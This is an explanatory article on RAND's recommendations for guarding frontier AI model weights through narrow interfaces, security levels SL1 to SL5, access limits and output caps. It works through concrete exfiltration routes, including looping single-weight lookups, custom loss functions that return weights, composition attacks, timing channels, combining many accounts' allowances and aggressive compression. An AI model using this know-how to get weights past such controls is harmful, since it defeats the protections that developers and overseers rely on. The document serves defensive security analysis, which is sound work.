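# Restricting access to AI model weights through narrow interfaces: what RAND recommended and how far laboratories have adopted it

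## What is a narrow interface to model weights, and why would a laboratory want one?

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the weights, knows the model's architecture (how its computation is arranged) and can rent enough processors can run the model. Many people who work on a model need to use its weights every day, but far fewer need to read the numbers themselves.

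A narrow interface is a restricted way to use or train a model, designed to prevent the person or program using it from copying the weights. The alternative is raw weight access, which lets them read the weights directly and therefore copy them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), proposed that AI companies make narrow interfaces the normal way for their own staff to work with their most capable models. The report lists them under "permitted interfaces"; others call them "hardened interfaces".

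### The file and the two researchers

A model with 500 billion weights takes up 1 terabyte (TB) at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. Engineers can round each weight to 4 bits, a form of compression called quantisation, which shrinks the model to 250 gigabytes (GB), less than many laptops hold. RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models (the most capable of their time) already took up 1 TB or more. It advised defenders to calculate a model's size at 4 bits per weight, whatever precision the laboratory uses, because 4-bit copies still perform decently and would be good enough for a thief.

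A thief may not even need the whole model. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's lead author pointed to "mixture of experts" models, which contain several sub-networks, say eight, and send each piece of text through only some of them. Nevo suggested that one of the eight might be enough for a thief with a specific purpose. With 4-bit rounding as well, the terabyte would shrink to about 31 GB. He offered the idea as a caution against overconfidence and did not claim that anyone had done it. Sub-networks in real models usually share other layers and don't necessarily divide the work by subject, so one stolen on its own may be of little use.

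Laboratories save weights in checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model taken during training, so that they can resume a run after a crash or study an earlier version. A checkpoint from the middle of training is often several times larger than the weights alone because it also contains running averages that the software needs to continue training, but not to run the model.

Suppose two researchers at the same company are trying to find out why the 500-billion-weight model answers some question badly. One of them loads a checkpoint on a machine she controls. Her code can read every weight, so it can also copy them all elsewhere. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, copying the full terabyte takes a little over two hours, and copying the 4-bit version takes 33 minutes. An intruder who has taken over her account can do the same, and so can malicious code hidden in a software library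 that her program imports.

Her colleague sends prompts to a service that holds the checkpoint and gets back text, or at most logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) before one is chosen. She can keep whatever comes back, but even a million saved answers of a thousand words each, about 6 GB of English text, would contain no weights. She could use the text to train an imitation of the model, a real loss that a narrow interface does not by itself prevent. But if the company closes her account, she can no longer use the original.

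The company has no such remedy against a copied checkpoint. Nevo said in the interview that a company also loses most of its other defences when the file is stolen. Monitoring the company's service does not cover a model that runs elsewhere, and a thief can train the model a little further to remove the refusals its developer trained into it. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, similarly observes that when developers publish a model's weights, people who run the model on their own hardware are harder to monitor than people who use it through a web page or an API (an application programming interface, which lets customers' software send requests to a company's model).

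Nevo remarked that everyone who uses a commercial chatbot already has access to its weights in some sense, through an interface that permits only inference (running the model to get an output). RAND proposed extending this arrangement to the laboratory's own staff, whose needs are much more varied.

### Who and what touches the weights

RAND sorts the places where a company has to protect a model into five environments. The first is training, where processors read and rewrite the weights at every step and send checkpoints to storage. The second is the research environment, which covers work on large models that have already been trained, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), but not experiments on small ones. It also includes debugging and much interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations to work out how it arrives at its outputs.

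The next two environments, internal deployment and public API deployment, are technically similar. In both, inference servers load the weights and answer requests, but internal deployment serves the company itself and the public API serves customers. The public version can involve more than plain text, because some customers want the likelihoods of individual tokens and some want to fine-tune the model on their own data. On-premises deployment differs because a separate organisation runs the model independently, so a copy of the weights leaves the developer's control.

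Programs do much of the reading of weights in these five places. A person who never opens a checkpoint may still be able to change the code of a training job or an inference server that does, which is nearly as useful for stealing weights. RAND therefore counts editing such code as a sensitive interaction, alongside direct access to the weights. Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure", with sprawling dependencies on outside code, and said that some widely used tools carry warnings in their documentation against using them in a secure environment.

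### Why the weights in particular

RAND singled out the weights from a laboratory's other secrets, such as its training data, source code and research ideas, partly because they embody nearly everything the company has paid for. It cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting the data and the algorithmic improvements. By RAND's figures, running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so the GPT-4 training bill would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. This comparison somewhat understates a thief's costs, because the price per token assumes that somebody already owns the machines, and a 1 TB model needs thirteen 80 GB processors just to hold it in memory. At 4 bits per weight it fits on four, which isn't much of an obstacle for a criminal group or a state.

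*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up study on protecting research know-how, complicates the ranking of weights above training methods. A thief can use stolen weights at once, without further research. A stolen training method is useful only to someone with enough computing power, data and talent to apply it, but it can improve every model they build from then on. For a rich competitor, the method may well be worth more. For someone who wants to misuse one dangerous model soon, the weights are worth more, and Nevo said that this second kind of thief worried him most. The company having a better model a few months later would not ease that worry.

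RAND also argues that weights are easier to defend than a model's architecture or training data. An architecture is compact enough for an engineer to memorise, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public sources that the company doesn't control. Weights are too big to memorise and can be stored in a few central places, and their size makes copying easier to notice or block. That last advantage shrinks as compression improves, and RAND concedes that it could disappear if much smaller models became dangerous.

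Narrow interfaces depend on the observation that most uses of the weights do not require flexible read access to all of them. Inference plainly doesn't require it, but whether interpretability and debugging do is more contested. If a company has decided to publish a model's weights, there is no value in guarding its own copy, because anybody can download them.

### What happens when many people hold a copy

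Nevo said in August 2024 that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the laboratories he thought took security most seriously. He gave the example of a chief executive with 50 employees who is 98 per cent sure that each would not steal the weights, allowing for bribes, threats and appeals to ideology. The chance that none of the 50 would steal them is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves nearly a two-in-three chance of a leak.

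The calculation is crude, as Nevo said himself. It assumes that the 50 people act independently, and the result depends heavily on the 98 per cent figure. At 99.9 per cent, the chance that nobody steals anything is about 74 per cent even with 300 people. But no employer can tell a 98 per cent employee from a 99.9 per cent one, and with either figure the risk grows with each person added. A company can give fewer people access, and RAND does propose limits, or it can restrict what people can do with their access. A narrow interface is attractive because it does the second, letting a researcher keep doing her work without the security of the weights depending on her honesty.

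Two leaks of well-known models give a little evidence on this point. By RAND's count in 2024, the weights of a model near the frontier of its day had leaked irreversibly once, or twice on a looser reading. One case was Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in early 2023. According to Nevo, Meta had been giving the weights to almost anyone who asked and planned to release them openly anyway; he understood that one recipient had published them. Nobody had to break into Meta, because outsiders already held complete copies, and the weights were only as secure as the least careful recipient kept them.

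The other was Miqu, a model from the French company Mistral, which leaked in January 2024. It was close to the model Mistral sold as Mistral Medium, and was more capable than the models the company gave away, though not its best. Mistral's chief executive said the company had distributed the model to customers quite openly, and blamed the leak on a customer's "overenthusiastic employee", who had uploaded the file anonymously to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The leak was a failure at the on-premises end of RAND's list. A strict interface between Mistral's own researchers and its servers would not have prevented it, because the customer had its own copy.

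Neither company was trying very hard to keep its model secret, so we can infer little from these cases about how a well-guarded model would fare. Nevo didn't regard them as the kind of event his study was about. The cases do show that a leak can happen without hacking, and that nobody can recall the file afterwards.

### Five levels of security

Whether a narrow interface is worth the trouble depends on which attackers the company wants to keep out. RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should stop. Its descriptions of those attackers, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint in full, give rough figures for the people, time and money behind a single operation.

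| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups, and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have far less but start with access |
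| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in the few operations they care about most | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

For each level, RAND also lists the measures that it and its experts thought necessary, including all those from the levels below. These lists are estimates, and RAND says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. RAND words the goal for SL5 more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of their efforts, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most such efforts. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5.

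SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, meaning people with legitimate access to a laboratory's systems or attackers using such a person's account. RAND puts one disgruntled researcher in the same class as a ten-person gang with a million dollars to spend. The two cost about the same to defend against and call for many of the same defences because both are likely to be past the first barrier already, since the researcher works behind it and the gang may know of software flaws that nobody else has discovered.

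Interfaces therefore become necessary at the step from SL2 to SL3. RAND does not include insiders among the attackers that SL2 should stop, though it warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company at SL2 encrypts its weights, keeps them off laptops and logs who accesses them, but its researchers may still copy them to another server to work on. At SL3 researchers may no longer make that copy, and everyone who works with the weights must use an interface that makes copying difficult. A company that lets a researcher keep a checkpoint on her own networked machine does not meet SL3, even if the machine is behind a good firewall.

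## What did RAND recommend, and how far did its experts agree?

RAND's measures for each security level come mainly from interviews. According to its methodology chapter, it consulted 32 experts: eight senior security staff and six other senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies, six government information security specialists, six people from the wider security industry and two who study insider threats. The concluding chapter gives the total as 31, without explanation. More than half of the experts worked, or had worked, at the kind of company that would have to follow the advice, so they knew what was practical there but also had reasons to dislike measures that slow research.

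RAND's interviewers asked each expert which attacks and defences companies were overlooking, what the expert would advocate after weighing benefits against costs, and whom else to talk to. They varied the wording and sometimes skipped questions, so the interviews were not a survey. When RAND writes that "some experts" held a view, a reader can't tell whether it means three people or fifteen. RAND also warns that not every expert supported every recommendation.

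RAND used the interviews and published literature to compile a list of 38 ways to steal weights, most of them with a documented case of use against a real system. Experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. They commented on drafts of the estimates and debated them at in-person workshops, but most gave feedback on only a minority of the 38 methods. RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of single numbers.

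RAND used the scores to help decide at which level a defence should first appear. Bribing or persuading an employee got the lowest score (at most a 20 per cent chance of success) for amateurs and opportunistic hackers, but a score equivalent to 60 to 80 per cent for the attackers SL3 should stop, so defences against a bribed employee start at SL3. Planting a trained agent among the job applicants got the lowest score even for these attackers, and became plausible only for the state-backed groups SL4 should stop. RAND then settled the final lists of defences through rounds of comment and compromise, and it shows no calculation for many of the numbers in them.

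RAND set up no procedure for checking whether a company meets the benchmarks, so a company that announces it has reached SL3 is relying on its own interpretation of them unless an outsider has assessed it. Irregular, the security company whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the study, describes the benchmarks as "preliminary" on its web page *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### The access rules, from SL2 to SL5

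At SL2 a company may give everyone on the relevant development team access to the weights. Each person logs in with a physical security key and must use it again after a minute or so, and the company records every interaction in a log that nobody can edit. RAND is less clear about copies of the weights. It calls it critical in its overview of SL2 to centralise all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, but accepts in the detailed rules that several untracked copies may exist on the internal network. The rules on encryption and access control still apply to each copy, and the company must either block copies that break the rules or search for them regularly.

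At SL3 the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one copy each for training, research and production. It may rent the machines that hold them from a cloud provider, but it does not share those machines with other organisations or use them for less secure work.

At SL3, even authorised people lose direct read access to the weights. They work through one of three kinds of interface: functions that the security team has reviewed and found hard to abuse, a machine that runs any code but lets little data out, or an isolated network. The isolated network is in tension with the ban on direct reading, since people inside it may run any code on the weights and read as much as they want. RAND allows this because those people should have no way to take the results out. The computers have no outside connections, and guards or similar measures keep storage devices from entering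 or leaving the room.

At SL4 the company relies on hardware instead of software at the most critical points. It keeps the weights in a protected setup, which can be a single device or a whole data centre, and everything that enters or leaves passes through specialised hardware. This hardware can't run arbitrary code and does little beyond accepting requests for inference and, if the company needs it, training. The company also limits how much data can leave the setup, for instance by using cables with limited bandwidth, so that the yearly total across all connections stays below a set share of the weights' size. RAND gives 5 per cent as an example and says that choosing the threshold needs more research.

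The corresponding cap at SL3 applies only to the machine that runs any code, while at SL4 it applies to every connection, including the one that carries answers to customers. RAND suspects that cloud providers' standard services can't meet the SL4 storage rules, though a more customized service might. For a company that rents most of its processors, this may be a bigger obstacle than any inconvenience to its researchers.

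SL5 offers two ways of storing the weights, and RAND expects a company to need both. In the first, training and research that needs direct access to the weights would take place on a completely isolated network, where nobody may work with the system alone. Several people must approve anything that leaves the network, and it must leave on media that hold at most 1% of the full weights. No more than 50 GB in total may leave each month.

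RAND proposes serving the model to users from a device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that stores and uses cryptographic keys without revealing them. Organisations that vouch for the identity of websites protect their most valuable keys with these modules. An AI version would store the weights, run the model and fine-tune it, but would have no function for outputting the weights. A finished model could leave the isolated network only inside such a device. In 2024 RAND knew of no existing AI version and left many questions open, including how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the results of fine-tuning.

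The allowance of 50 GB a month adds up to 600 GB a year, which is more than half of the 1 TB model in the earlier example and over twice the size of its 4-bit version, whereas 5 per cent of that model is only 50 GB a year. SL5 is still no laxer than SL4, because it includes every SL4 control and its monthly figure also counts discs and documents that people carry out by hand. But the ceiling alone would not stop someone from stealing the model gradually, so the protection depends on reviewers noticing when somebody repeatedly asks to take out large files that no human can read.

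### A hundred people, fifty and twenty

RAND sets numerical limits on access only at SL3. At that level, a company may let up to 100 people use the machine that runs any code but limits the output. It may let up to 50 into the isolated network, where they can read the weights directly, and up to 20 copy the weights.

RAND doesn't explain where these numbers come from or whether the groups overlap. If they don't overlap, 170 people have some form of special access, which is not obviously fewer than the "hundreds" Nevo described in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. The difference is in what the 170 can do with their access. RAND also gives 50 accounts as an example of a hard limit for the limited-output machine, but its access rules allow 100 people.

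RAND also recommends that staff get approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, each time they copy the full weights, say for a new data centre. They should agree the number of copies beforehand and keep each one inside the access-control system. No third-party service should have access to the weights. Staff should have to renew their permissions from time to time, and should view sensitive code through a web page instead of keeping it on their own machines. Security staff should also review sensitive actions before they take effect, which RAND admits may cause significant delay.

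RAND recommends that at least two people approve any change to the interface's code, so that no single engineer can quietly add a function that returns the weights. It insists that nobody should be able to bypass the second approval, for example with the "force" option that many code-management systems offer. At SL4, it adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing a change and adopting it. Without this delay, an intruder who controlled two employees' computers could propose a malicious change at night and approve it before anyone woke up.

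We can roughly estimate how much the second approval helps from Nevo's example of 50 employees, in which the chance of at least one thief was about 64 per cent. With 20 employees, it falls to 33 per cent. If a theft needs two willing people, the chance that the group contains them is about 26 per cent with 50 employees and 6 per cent with 20. On these figures, requiring a second person helps slightly more than cutting the group from 50 to 20, and the two thieves would still have to find each other. The calculation assumes, as Nevo did, that each employee's chance of being a thief is independent of the others'. It also assumes that approvers read what they approve, and in a busy company they may not.

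RAND sets no limit on how many people may edit the interface code, and its limits of 100, 50 and 20 people don't include them. RAND treats their edits as sensitive and subjects them to review, but any two editors acting together could undo the restrictions on everybody else. A company could therefore meet all three limits and still have a large engineering team in which any two members could get round them.

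### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On SL3, some wanted slightly more security overall, some slightly less, and others would have added or removed a few measures. Above SL3, they disagreed about fundamentals. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while at the other, some thought no system could ever present a significant hurdle to the most capable states. A company that believed either would have little reason to pay for SL5.

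RAND's experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some strongly maintained that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others replied that so deep a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND did find growing agreement among the experts that insiders are a significant source of risk and that addressing it deserves significant effort.

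RAND says that narrower and more secure interfaces can considerably ease the trade-off between security and productivity. This approach has considerable merit, but it doesn't fully satisfy either camp.

RAND's limit of 20 people who can make a full copy of the weights just about satisfies the experts who wanted the low tens, if those are the people they were counting. If they meant anyone who can run their own code on the weights, SL3 exceeds their number, because it allows at least 100 people and perhaps 150. They could then accept SL3 only if they believed that the output limit holds and that nobody smuggles a drive out of the isolated room. Someone who thinks skilled insiders usually get around technical controls has good reason to keep asking for fewer insiders.

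The other camp objected that cutting raw access to the weights was infeasible, unnecessary or unjustified. Interfaces help only with the first objection, and only if researchers can do their work through them. RAND concedes that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, need full access to the weights and would not qualify. An expert who thinks the cut unnecessary has no reason to support it just because interfaces make it easier. Whether the cut is justified depends on how dangerous or valuable the model is, which RAND deliberately leaves open. It notes a lively debate about how far different models need securing, if at all.

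RAND also reports "heated debate" among experts over limiting the output of systems that have access to the weights. Some called such limits an incredibly useful tool that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others said that they don't work and would severely harm legitimate use. Yet one of RAND's three interfaces, the one meant for the largest group of researchers, is such a limit. RAND is therefore settling one disagreement with a measure that its experts also disagreed about, which weakens the answer further. At SL3, a company that sides with the sceptics could rely on reviewed functions and the isolated network instead. At SL4 it could not avoid the limit, because the limit covers everything.

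Both sides may be right about different limits. A researcher studying why a model fails on some question usually takes away a few charts and numbers, so a cap on her output may hardly hinder her. A cap would restrict a commercial service much more. For a 1 TB model, 5 per cent a year works out at about 1.6 kilobytes per second, or some 350 tokens of plain English, shared among everyone who uses that protected setup. Compressing the text would raise the number of tokens a few times over, but that is still very little for a popular chatbot. The company could build more setups, each with its own allowance, but a thief with access to twenty of them could in principle take a different twentieth of the model from each. RAND doesn't record which kind of limit its experts had in mind.

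The interviews also make it hard to tell how much the interfaces contribute. RAND found more agreement about which measures belong in each list than about which ones contribute most. The two points on which many experts overwhelmingly agreed were modern, well-built security foundations and confidential computing, which means running a model inside a hardware-protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read. RAND judged confidential computing achievable in the near term but not yet ready for production in mid-2024. It can support a narrow interface, since the protected area can block any code that outputs weights. The broad support for confidential computing doesn't extend to limits on people or output, and RAND observed that the measures expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture caused the most controversy at SL4 and SL5.

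### What RAND expected companies to do, and what has changed since

Despite this disagreement, RAND (2024) named eight urgent priorities in its summary. Three concern access directly: centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights, and hardening the interfaces against exfiltration (unauthorised removal of the weights). The others include programmes against insider threats, tests by skilled outside attackers and confidential computing. RAND wrote that most of the eight were feasible "within about a year given prioritization" and that frontier AI organisations had not yet implemented them comprehensively.

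That last remark is easy to overread, because it fits a company that had hardened only some of its interfaces as well as one that had done nothing. RAND names no company and publishes no count, and its interviewees included staff who had presumably told it things in confidence. By RAND's rough timeline, a company that took the advice seriously in mid-2024 should have finished most of the list by mid-2025. RAND marked only confidential computing as harder than the rest, so a company could hardly blame missing technology for a delay in reducing access or hardening its interfaces.

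RAND allowed much more time, perhaps five years, for defences against the most capable states. These defences include physical limits on bandwidth, isolated networks for training and research, and the tamper-resistant devices for serving models. RAND urged companies to start early but doubted that they would unless somebody asked them to.

RAND expected its benchmarks to need corrections, but it appears not to have revised them, so the 2024 figures of 100, 50 and 20 for weights still stand. The only changes it lists to the text are from June 2024, when it added acknowledgements, corrected formatting and added to the appendix on attack methods. The follow-up study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published in July 2026, adapts the framework to research know-how, with a separate five-level scale. Those levels depend mainly on dividing knowledge among the people who need it, because a limited-output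 interface can't protect an idea that someone could explain in a short conversation. Since 2024, outside groups such as the SL5 Task Force have also worked on their own standards.

RAND has become more optimistic about SL5, which it judged out of reach in 2024. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed SL5 facilities for running trained models and argued that companies or governments could build them now with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. It also uses mathematical proofs that the most critical components behave as intended.

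The two judgements conflict less than they seem to. The 2024 judgement covered a model's whole life, including training and research, and RAND was especially pessimistic about models connected to the internet. The new facilities would only run finished models, with limited connectivity, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. They would be little help to a laboratory's researchers, who change their code every day and want to look inside the model while it runs, because the facilities are designed to prevent both. RAND also asks interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping.

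## How would RAND's three kinds of interface work?

RAND suggests three kinds of interface for SL3, which it labels alternatives A (reviewed functions), B (any code, but limited output) and C (an isolated network). A company's security team can reject any it finds too weak or add its own. The company can use all three for different staff, as long as no copy of the weights sits outside them.

The researcher in the earlier example might be asking the 500-billion-weight model about dates. When she asks which day falls 90 days after another, its answer is often one day off. She wants to find the cause and then train the model to answer correctly.

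### Alternative A: a short list of functions

Under alternative A, the researcher never runs her own code on the machine that holds the weights. She calls functions that the security team has certified as difficult to abuse to extract the weights. The most restricted function, which customers also use indirectly, takes text and returns output tokens or logits. She can make some progress with this function alone. For example, she can send ten thousand date questions, notice that most of the errors involve periods that cross the end of February, and see from the logits whether the right answer was a close second.

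For trusted researchers, RAND adds two functions meant to support fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Both functions rely on how a language model computes. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them using its own weights. It then computes the logits from the last layer's output vectors.

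The researcher sends input vectors *x* to the forward call, which returns the results of the final layer, *h* = *f*(*x*, *W*), where *W* is the model's weights. She chooses a loss *L*, a number that measures how wrong *h* is. She then uses her own machine to calculate the gradient ∂*L*/∂*h*, which lists how the loss would change if each of those results were slightly larger. She sends this gradient to the backward call, which carries it back through the layers and returns the gradient for the input vectors, ∂*L*/∂*x* = (∂*h*/∂*x*)ᵀ ∂*L*/∂*h*.

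Suppose a model has a single weight and multiplies its input by it. The weight is 3, but the researcher can't see it. She sends in 2 and the forward call returns 6, but the right answer is 9. If her loss is the square of the difference, its gradient at the output is 2 × (6 − 9) = −6. She passes −6 to the backward call, which multiplies it by the hidden weight and returns −18. The minus sign means that a larger input would reduce the error, so she raises the input by a twentieth of 18, from 2 to 2.9, and the model now returns 8.7.

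The weight is still 3, and she has trained only the input. As RAND describes them, the two calls let her train things placed before or after the model. She could put a few extra vectors in front of each question and adjust them until the dates come out right. She could also train a small classifier to read the final-layer results and flag answers that are probably wrong. The backward call also helps with diagnosis, because it shows which words in the question affect the wrong answer most.

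Fine-tuning usually changes the model's weights. In the one-weight model, the weight's gradient is the output gradient times the input, or −6 × 2 = −12. Raising the weight by a twentieth of 12, from 3 to 3.6, would move the answer from 6 to 7.2. In a large model, each weight's gradient depends on the numbers that reached its layer, which only the server has. So the server must calculate the weight gradients, apply them and save the new weights, all inside the boundary.

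RAND does not describe this step, perhaps because ordinary training software calculates both kinds of gradient together. A company would still have to decide who sets the size of an update, who can undo it, and how much the researcher may learn by comparing the model before and after.

The source of the input vectors is another gap. A model looks up each token's vector in a table that is part of its weights. With 100,000 tokens and 10,000 numbers for each, the table contains a billion of the model's 500 billion weights. If a certified function looked up vectors for the researcher, she could copy the whole table, which is about 2 GB. A company might accept this, because the table is 0.2 per cent of the model and RAND thinks it is unclear whether even 1 per cent is useful enough to need protection.

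### How harmless-looking functions give the weights away

In the one-weight model, the researcher could have divided 6 by 2 and learned the weight from a single forward call. The security team has to be confident that no comparable method works on the real model. RAND stresses that this is a much stricter standard than checking that a function doesn't copy the weights directly, and gives two examples of functions that would fail it.

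One kind of interface reads a single weight by its index, which is its position in the list. A single weight is of no value on its own, but a user could write a loop that looks up every weight. At a million lookups per second, the loop would read 500 billion weights in under six days.

The other function runs the model with any loss function the researcher supplies and returns the loss. A thief could supply one that ignores the model's answers and returns a chosen weight instead. A standard 32-bit number has room for eight 4-bit weights, so the thief could collect eight per call. This danger is harder to spot because researchers often write their own loss functions, and legitimate ones may refer to the weights, for instance to penalise large values and keep training stable. The forward and backward calls avoid the problem because the researcher computes the loss on her own machine, where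 the loss function cannot read the weights.

It also matters that the forward call returns only the final layer's results. Much of a layer's work is multiplying a vector by a table of weights. If a function returned the result of one such multiplication for any vector the researcher chose, she could send a vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, and get back the table's first column. Moving the 1 to the second position would give her the second column, and 10,000 such calls would give her a whole table of 10,000 columns. Each of the final layer's results, however, mixes the effects of billions of weights. Separating those effects looks very hard, but RAND doesn't prove that it is, and it lists extracting weights through gradients and inference results among the unsolved problems at SL5.

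Reviewing each function separately isn't enough either. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, warn of "composition attacks", which combine individually authorised operations to extract data. For example, one function might return a layer's average response to a batch of inputs, while another lets the researcher remove an input from the batch. Neither function alone reveals the response to a single input, but she can calculate it from the averages before and after she removes that input.

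According to Thiergart and colleagues, the confidential-computing features of current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent such attacks. They see promise in chips that certify the order in which tasks run. Alternatively, a company could merge several operations into one program and run only programs that reviewers have verified both individually and in combination. This would not need the chip makers' help but may be more complicated for the company to build.

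Alternative A does not limit how much data the researcher receives. At 2 bytes per number, a forward call on 1,000 tokens returns 20 MB, and the matching backward call returns another 20 MB. One training pass over 10,000 examples of that length would therefore return 400 GB, which is larger than the 250 GB 4-bit version of the model. These results are not weights, and the researcher needs them for this kind of training.

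At SL3, RAND also limits how many inferences one account can make per second. It estimates that even at 100 tokens per second, a thief would probably need months to extract all the weights. The time depends greatly on what the function returns. A text token is one of perhaps 100,000 possibilities and carries at most about 17 bits, so returning 250 GB as text would take 37 years. At the same rate, the forward call returns 2 MB per second and reaches 250 GB in 35 hours. Both times are calculated from the number of bytes alone, whether or not anyone could turn those bytes into weights.

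An intruder who had taken over the server could hide the weights in the wording of ordinary answers, without having to reconstruct them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the server's outputs, so that the intruder either gets caught or has to leak the weights slowly.

### Alternative B: any code, little output

Under alternative B, the researcher sends her code to where the weights are stored. In RAND's example, a server has two connections. She uploads programs and data through one, which carries data only inwards, and receives her results through the other, which is limited to 400 KB per hour.

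Her program can ask the model the ten thousand date questions, record what happens in every layer, and test which layer loses the right date. This may produce terabytes of data, which stay on the server. She needs only a small table and a chart, say 50 KB, which arrive in seven and a half minutes. She can also fine-tune the weights, since the corrected checkpoint stays on the server too.

If her program crashes, a 5 MB error log would take 12.5 hours to arrive. The 20 MB from one forward call would take 50 hours. RAND expects companies will need to develop more compact ways of returning results, so that researchers don't use up their allowance by accident.

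The protection doesn't depend on anyone understanding the researcher's program. If the program imports a library containing malicious code, that code can read every weight but can send out only 400 KB per hour. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, states the principle that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

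Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, points out in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* that a limit of this kind would do little to protect smaller secrets, such as source code or a dissident's emails. The post applies the idea to a whole data centre that serves customers. Such a data centre has to send out far more data than a research server does.

The limit holds only if the company counts the data somewhere that the researcher's program can't interfere with. Redwood Research suggests splitting the signal in the fibre-optic cable to feed several separate monitors, and using a cable that is physically too slow to carry the weights out quickly. Monitors also have to check the timing of messages, because a program can encode data by delaying some replies by a few milliseconds, without sending any extra bytes. A connection meant only for incoming data can also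 leak, because ordinary network protocols send back acknowledgements. RAND does not say how to enforce the limit at SL3 and asks for hardware enforcement only at SL4 and above.

### RAND's output figures

RAND gives three examples of a suitable limit: less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year, 400 KB per hour, and 1 GB per month for each approved researcher. These limits are not very consistent with each other. The results below are calculated for the 1 TB model and do not appear in RAND's text.

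At 400 KB per hour, 3.5 GB can leave in a year. This is 0.35 per cent of 1 TB, which is below 1 per cent, but it is 1.4 per cent of the 250 GB version with 4-bit weights, which RAND tells companies to use in their calculations. RAND also describes the rate as "about 100 bits per second", but 400 KB per hour is about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, per second, so RAND probably wrote bits where it meant bytes.

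The monthly allowance lets out much more data. One researcher with 1 GB per month can take out 12 GB per year, over three times what the 400 KB connection in the example can carry. Fifty accounts, the number RAND suggests as a hard limit, could take out 600 GB per year, which is 60 per cent of the full model and more than two complete copies of its 4-bit version. Keeping the yearly total below 1 per cent of the 1 TB model would limit each of the fifty accounts to about 17 MB per month, less than a single forward call returns.

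RAND defends the monthly allowance differently, arguing that even if one or more researchers used their full quota to steal weights, the theft would take long enough to be less feasible or less useful. This is convincing for one thief, who would need about 21 years to remove 250 GB and would end up with a very old model. But fifty accounts used together would need only five months, and the 100 people allowed to use such a machine under RAND's access rules would need two and a half months.

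| Copy the thief needs | One connection at 400 KB per hour | One account at 1 GB per month | 50 accounts at 1 GB per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB: the full model at 16 bits per weight | 285 years | 83 years | 20 months |
| 250 GB: the model at 4 bits per weight | 71 years | 21 years | 5 months |
| 100 GB: a tenth of the full size | 29 years | 8 years | 2 months |
| 62.5 GB: a quarter of the 4-bit version | 18 years | 5 years | 5 weeks |

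One intruder who controlled the system that hands out allowances might be able to use all fifty accounts. But every researcher using up the full quota month after month would look strange, and at SL3 RAND requires automated alarms for unusual amounts of traffic. The times in the last column are therefore close to the shortest a thief could hope for.

### How much of the model does a thief need?

The lower rows of the table follow RAND's advice to set the limit as if the model were at least ten times smaller than its current size in memory, and preferably smaller still. This margin allows for 4-bit rounding, for the theft of only part of a mixture-of-experts model (perhaps 25 per cent of its weights), and for size reductions that nobody has thought of yet. For the 1 TB model, it means assuming a size of 100 GB or less. One per cent of 100 GB per year is 1 GB for everyone combined, or about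 114 KB per hour, which is less than a third of RAND's own example.

Some evidence supports the advice. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note that engineers normally compress a model so that it still runs fast, whereas a thief can accept a recovery that is slow and takes a lot of computing. The researchers divided the weights into small groups, replaced each group with the closest entry in a short list of patterns, and then trained the restored model further to repair the damage. A model with 1.5 billion weights shrank to about a sixteenth of its size and did nearly as well as before on a standard test of knowledge. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell clearly more, though it was retrained on only a twentieth as much text.

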